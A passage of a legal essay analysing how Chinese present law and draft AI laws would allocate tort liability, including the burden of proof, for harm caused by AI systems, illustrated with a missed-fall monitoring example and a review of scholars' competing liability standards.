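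Version 2.0 followed on 7 November. According to 杨 (2026), *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, it adds detail on liability and on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. It covers questions such as whether a user must bear the loss when an agent orders the wrong meal, and whether asking an agent to make a payment gives it authority to act for the user in dealings with other people.

### One missed fall under each set of rules

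Suppose a man subscribes to a home-monitoring service for his mother, who lives alone. The company sells it purely as software, which analyses pictures from an ordinary camera and calls him if she falls. One evening she falls, but the software doesn't call him, and she lies on the floor until morning. The delay causes injuries that cost her 200,000 yuan. Both sides accept that a prompt call would have prevented this loss, but nobody can establish why the software failed or whether the company had been careful. The mother sues the company in tort.

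Under present law she probably gets nothing. If the court treats the software as a service, she has to prove fault, which she can't do. She could argue that it is a product, and her argument would be better than the one in the Hangzhou chatbot case, because a fall monitor has one fixed purpose and testers can measure how often it misses a fall. But she would then have to prove a defect, and one missed fall may not be enough, since even a good monitor will miss some.

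Under version 1.0 of the CASS model law, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If the claimant must prove a breach, she gets nothing on this evidence. If the company must prove that it complied, it can't, and it pays 200,000 yuan.

She might have a way around the first reading. Article 33 of the model law requires developers and providers to ensure they can trace and locate problems after an accident. She could argue that a company unable to explain the failure has broken this duty. The company would reply that it had kept all the required records and that engineers can't always explain why a model missed something. If the court agreed with her, the company would have to prove it was not at fault.

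The CUPL draft gives a clearer answer once the service has been classified. If it is ordinary AI, she has to prove a breach, which she cannot do on this evidence, so she gets nothing. If it is critical AI, the company has to prove that it was not at fault, which it also cannot do, so it pays the full 200,000 yuan. She would argue that the service is critical because one meant to summon help after a fall has a significant impact on life, and the company would reply that it only passes on a message.

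An ordinary provider could still lose if it had never carried out the compulsory risk assessment. Article 85 requires damage and a breach, but does not expressly require the breach to have caused the damage. A court would probably look for some connection, and the provider would argue that the missing assessment did not stop the software from calling. Article 95's exclusion for the use of AI in family affairs should not help the provider, because it covers the family's use of the service and not the business of providing it.

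Under the Zhejiang draft she would probably get nothing from the company, whether or not the service counted as high-impact, because the Civil Code would still require her to prove fault. She could demand an explanation, but a company that doesn't know why its software failed may have a good reason for not giving one. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help much if the insurer paid only when the company was liable. Her best hope would be the relief fund, but its rules would have to make clear whether she could claim when she knows which company ran the service but nobody knows whether it was responsible.

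If the company proved that it fulfilled every legal duty, tested the software properly and used the safety measures common in the industry, it would owe nothing under present law or any of the drafts, even if the service was critical AI. For critical AI, proving only that it complied with the draft's duties might not be enough, because the provider has to disprove fault and a court could expect more care than the statute's minimum. The mother would also be less likely to get money from the relief fund, because the fund is meant for victims of a tort and the company would have shown that it did not commit one.

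The table shows what she would probably receive, in yuan. For the Zhejiang draft, "critical" means high-impact.

| Rules | Ordinary AI, care unproven | Critical AI, care unproven | Company proves full compliance and care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | 0 | 0 (no such class) | 0 |
| CASS model law 1.0 | 0 if she must prove the breach; 200,000 if the company must disprove it | The same (no such class) | 0 |
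| CUPL draft | 0 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Zhejiang draft 1.0 | 0 from the company; possibly a payment from the fund | 0 from the company; possibly a payment from the fund | 0 from the company; a payment from the fund is less likely |

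## The arguments over which standard is right

In the missed-fall example, whether the mother recovered her 200,000 yuan depended mainly on which side had the burden of proof, because nobody could establish whether the company had been careful. Chinese scholars disagree about who should bear a loss like this. Some argue from the dangers of the technology, and others from the right the victim has lost.

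### Treating AI as a product

In *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* (2021), Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng argue for strict liability. They wrote before the Civil Code took effect, but the rules on defective products have changed little since.

Supporters of strict liability claim that ordinary fault does not work for autonomous systems, because the person in a driverless car is only a passenger and the law does not judge the conduct of a program. This argument is not very convincing, because a court can still judge the company that designed and tested the car. Their argument about prevention is better. Only the people behind a system can redesign or recall it, so making them pay for harm gives them a reason to make it safer. Fault liability gives them the same reason in theory, but in practice only if courts can tell when a company has been careless.

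Ning and Li would extend strict liability to designers, since the company that designs an AI system often doesn't build the machine. The designer would also be liable for harm caused by what the system learns after sale. If a self-driving car learned on its own to drift and crashed while parking that way, Ning and Li would blame the designer for allowing it to learn this.

They would also reverse the burden of proof on design defects. The victim would show from the system's outward behaviour that the harm came from its design. The designer would then have to prove that the design was not defective or that the defect did not cause the harm. Designers would keep the development-risk defence, but they could not use it merely because a system had learned to do something unexpected, since anyone who releases a system that learns can foresee that this will sometimes happen.

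Their test for a defect works fairly well for cars. They apply it to the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in the United States in 2018. The car was defective if it failed to detect her or reacted too late, but not if it detected her and could not have avoided the collision.

The proposal is much harder to apply to services that only produce text. Ning and Li have devices such as cars and robots in mind, and they classify AI as a product partly because companies make it for sale. Their one example involving text is a chatbot that picks up bad language and insults a user. They would treat a breach of ethical standards as a defect, but hurt feelings are not the injury or property damage that product law covers. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* would allow some AI output to count as a product, but that solves only part of the problem.

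It is also unclear what would make a text service defective. If a chatbot invented a fact, the designer would have to prove that a model which sometimes does this is not defective. A court that expected perfect accuracy would always find a defect, while one that compared the model with others of its time would be asking nearly the same question as in a fault case. The case for strict product liability is therefore strong for machines that injure people but much weaker for chatbots.

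### Grading liability by risk

Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law would put products and services under one liability system. In the abstract of *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024), he proposes strict liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and fault liability for low-risk AI. Victims would normally claim first from a provider or user, not the developer, so they would not have to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake.

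Zheng argues for strict liability at the top level because it would compensate victims fully, spread the risks of AI fairly and avoid contradictions between liability rules. The last point probably concerns cases where a robot and an online service do the same job but face different standards.

To illustrate the argument about spreading risk, suppose a monitoring service has a million subscribers and its failures injure 20 people a year, at a cost of 200,000 yuan each. Compensating all of them would cost 4 million yuan a year, or 4 yuan per subscriber. Without compensation, each victim would bear the full 200,000 yuan.

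Spreading the loss across subscribers works less well for a new company with only 5,000 of them. A single injury would cost it 40 yuan per subscriber, and it could not predict whether there would be zero injuries or three in a given year, so it would need affordable insurance. The argument also does not show that the company must spread the loss, since a public relief fund like the one in the Zhejiang draft could do so too.

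Xu Rongling of the Internet Governance Institute in Hangzhou objects to grading liability by risk. Xu's *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* (2025) traces the idea to the European Union's risk-based regulation of AI, which the Chinese drafts tend to follow while remaining vague about tort law. Xu argues in the abstract that risk grades belong to administrative law, which should protect the public interest, and that tort standards should depend on the kind of right harmed, with a general clause for new risks where necessary.

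Suppose a high-risk medical system recommends a dangerous dose to one patient and leaks another patient's address. Under Zheng's proposal, the provider would presumably be strictly liable for both. Under Xu's, the standard for the leak would depend on how the law protects personal information, and the Personal Information Protection Law already presumes fault. Zhu Xiaofeng, a professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, divides cases similarly in the abstract of *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026). When AI generates false personal information, Zhu would presume fault if a handler of personal information committed the infringement and apply ordinary fault otherwise. Outside China, Soyer and Tettenborn favour strict liability for death and injury but fault for harm to reputation in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*.

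However, the Civil Code does not consistently base the standard on the kind of right infringed either. Liability for a broken leg can require proof of fault, presume fault or be strict, depending on whether a cyclist, a falling tree or a defective machine broke it. In the abstract of *非法利用与重复生成* (2025), Yang Lixin and Huang Lu would even apply two standards to the same right, copyright in AI-generated pictures. They would presume fault if someone's own AI tool generates the protected picture again, but require proof of fault if someone merely uses the picture unlawfully.

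Xu also concedes that AI can cause severe harm, that information about it is hard to obtain and that those responsible may well escape lawsuits. Xu sees these as reasons for regulation, but they are also reasons to make lawsuits easier, because a fine paid to the government does not compensate the victim.

Zhou Hui, who led the work on the CASS model law, warns in the 2024 symposium by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues that unclear risk grades could disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. Companies and victims would have even more reason to dispute a grade if it also decided liability. Xu is probably right that a regulator's grade should not decide every claim against a company, but limiting strict liability to bodily injury by high-risk systems would avoid much of this objection.

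### Does "high risk" justify strict liability?

Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, argues that classifying an AI system as high-risk does not by itself justify strict liability. The abstract distinguishes legal risk from mere danger and supports keeping fault as the general rule. The Civil Code's examples of ultra-hazardous activities suggest why the distinction matters. Explosives can kill people even if everyone handles them correctly, and strict liability makes their users pay for harm that care can't prevent. A regulator might call a recruitment program high-risk because its mistakes could deny people jobs, but careful design and checking may prevent most of those mistakes.

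This is a good reason not to rely on the label alone, but it does not rule out strict liability for particular machines. A self-driving lorry is physically dangerous, and even a carefully designed one will probably hit someone eventually.

Wu also favours fault because it lets courts examine what each party did. A provider would not automatically escape liability, or have it reduced, just because a user directly caused the harm. Wu would make an exception for non-commercial, fully open-source systems, while accepting that open release can make misuse more likely. People harmed by those systems would have to seek compensation from someone other than the provider, perhaps a user who cannot pay.

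The argument for fault is stronger where AI produces only words. Cheng Xiao, the Tsinghua professor who commented on the Hangzhou chatbot judgment, develops it in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026), an article on defamation by generative AI. Cheng treats a chatbot's output as the provider's own act. The provider influences the output through its data, algorithms and training, and regulations require it to prevent false and harmful content. It therefore cannot use the notice rule for internet platforms to avoid liability. (The 2026 Opinions, which appeared six months later, apply that rule to generative AI by analogy.)

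The victim must still prove fault to obtain damages. Cheng would have the court first examine whether the provider met its statutory duties, such as checking the quality of data labels. Breaking a duty meant to keep output accurate would count as negligence. But these duties require effort, not perfect results, so a false answer alone does not prove a breach. If the provider met its duties, or the law imposed none, the court would ask whether the technology of the time could have prevented the error. Cheng cites a 2025 article by Wang Liming, a leading Chinese civil-law scholar, in support of this test.

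Cheng's test is more useful to victims when a chatbot searches the web. The provider is then partly in the position of someone repeating another's statement, and must make reasonable checks. A genuine link supporting the statement would normally be enough, even if the linked page turned out to be wrong. A link to a nonexistent page would show negligence, as would a quotation that appears nowhere online. A victim can prove either with a saved copy of the answer, without access to the company's files. Negligence is harder to prove when the search function is off, because the court must consider how far existing technology can prevent hallucinations.

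Under Article 995 of the Civil Code, victims don't need to prove fault to demand that a provider stop damaging their reputation. For many people defamed by a chatbot, stopping the damage may matter more than compensation.

Damages may be modest anyway. Xu Wei of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law argues in the abstract of *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025) that providers are usually only negligent and that each answer often reaches few people. He would exclude harm caused by others spreading the content and would not usually award damages for mental distress. If courts agree, a claimant could easily spend more on experts than she would recover.

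### What victims can prove about an opaque system

The best objection to fault liability is that a victim often cannot see what the company did. Fang writes that without clear rules, victims of AI have often struggled to enforce their rights and hold anyone responsible. According to the abstract of *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, which nevertheless supports fault as the basic rule, opacity can distort a provider's duties. Providers may have to take excessive precautions, or they may escape liability because nobody could predict what the system would do.

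Some of this opacity exists because companies keep matters such as testing secret. Wu would address this with transparency duties and rules requiring companies to disclose evidence, and would not extend presumptions of fault too far. If the records exist and are reasonably complete, disclosure may be all the victim needs.

A fault claim can still succeed when even the company cannot explain an error, because fault concerns the company's conduct. The mother in the missed-fall example does not need to know why the software failed to show that nobody tested it in a dark room. But she may struggle to prove that such a test would have prevented her injury. Zhu says causation is particularly hard to prove when AI generates false personal information, and presuming fault would not by itself solve that problem.

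Courts may already be easing the victim's burden of proof in some cases. Cheng quotes a Hangzhou copyright judgment under which a generative AI provider is not at fault if it can prove that an ordinary provider would have had difficulty spotting the infringement, or that it took the necessary measures available at the time. Otherwise, the court should find it at fault. This looks very much like presumed fault, although the court was applying a fault standard. Without a statute, a victim cannot count on other judges taking the same approach.

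### Presumed fault and the compliance file

The best-known proponents of presumed fault have said little in its favour, though it looks like a natural compromise. In the 2024 symposium, Zhang Linghan says the CUPL draft puts heavier duties on critical AI so that it can reduce the burden on everyone else and leave companies room to make mistakes. Zhou likewise wants duties to match risks, with relief for companies that have acted diligently and for some open-source providers. These are reasons to treat AI systems differently from one another, but neither scholar explains in the symposium why the company should have to disprove fault.

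The best argument for presumed fault is that the company controls the evidence. If the company loses whenever the facts remain unclear, it has a reason to keep good records even where no regulator checks them.

Suppose AI systems injure 100 people, and all of them can prove harm and causation. The evidence shows that the company was careless in 30 cases and careful in 40, and is unclear in the other 30. Suppose also that better disclosure resolves 20 of the unclear cases, 10 in favour of the victims and 10 in favour of the company. The table shows how many victims would receive compensation.

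| Standard | Before better disclosure | After better disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | 30 | 40 |
| Presumed fault | 60 | 50 |
| Strict liability | 100 | 100 |

The figures are invented, but they show how Wu's proposal relates to the drafters'. Disclosure reduces the difference between fault and presumed fault from 30 victims to 10. It also helps careful companies under presumed fault, because they can now prove they took care. Presumed fault still affects the outcome in cases that disclosure cannot resolve.

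Presumed fault would lose much of its benefit to victims if a company could disprove fault with a compliance file alone. The company could produce its risk assessment, test reports and logs, and the victim would again have to find something wrong with them. A large company will nearly always have such a file, but it may show only that staff completed the required forms, not that they dealt with a known problem.

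Cheng's test for negligence suggests a better rule, under which the company would also have to show that it had used the measures reasonably available to prevent this kind of error. In the missed-fall case, a general safety assessment would not be enough if competitors had solved the same problem with a cheap second sensor. This rule would make the presumption worthwhile, but trials would be longer and more technical.

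Small companies would find it harder to assemble the evidence needed to rebut a presumption of fault. If the necessary testing and records cost 500,000 yuan a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning 1 billion yuan, but 10% for one earning 5 million. The CUPL draft would spare many small companies by limiting the presumption to critical AI, but it would still cover a small developer of diagnostic software, whose mistakes can injure patients as badly as a large company's.

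Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, proposes in the symposium simpler filing procedures and fewer items to register for small companies. That could save them money, but excusing them from record-keeping could hurt them under presumed fault, because they would have less evidence that they took care. Help with testing or insurance would be safer for the companies and better for victims.

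### Evidence and assertion about innovation

Nearly everyone in this debate discusses how liability affects innovation, but there is little evidence. Shen reports that the most disputed issue in drafting the 2026 Opinions was whether rules might obstruct technology and industry. He and Sun share the court's view that heavier liability could discourage innovation. This is plausible, especially for a company that cannot insure against a rare but very large claim. But Shen gives no example of a Chinese company that abandoned or delayed a product because of liability.

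Cheng Ying comes closer to offering evidence. She says an unbalanced division of liability affects innovation and investment, and providers often have too little control to bear all the liability. She also cites surveys that found small AI companies generally know little about the current regulatory system, and warns that identical rules could favour large companies. She gives no figures from the surveys, and the finding concerns regulation, not who must prove fault in court.

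The industry's growth doesn't settle the matter either. People's Court Daily puts China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. It reached that size with fault as the usual rule for AI services, but it might have grown just as fast under presumed fault. Chinese carmakers have kept developing driver assistance while facing strict liability for defective cars. That is some evidence against the strongest warnings about strict liability, though carmakers are large, can buy insurance and pay only if the victim proves a defect.

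Supporters of strict liability also rely on an untested prediction. Ning and Li expect it to make designers invest more in safety, but they do not measure whether it has done so in any industry. Strict liability could also lead a company to withdraw a useful product or raise its price. A medical AI system that prevents more injuries than it causes might then reach fewer patients, and those who went without it would have nobody to sue.
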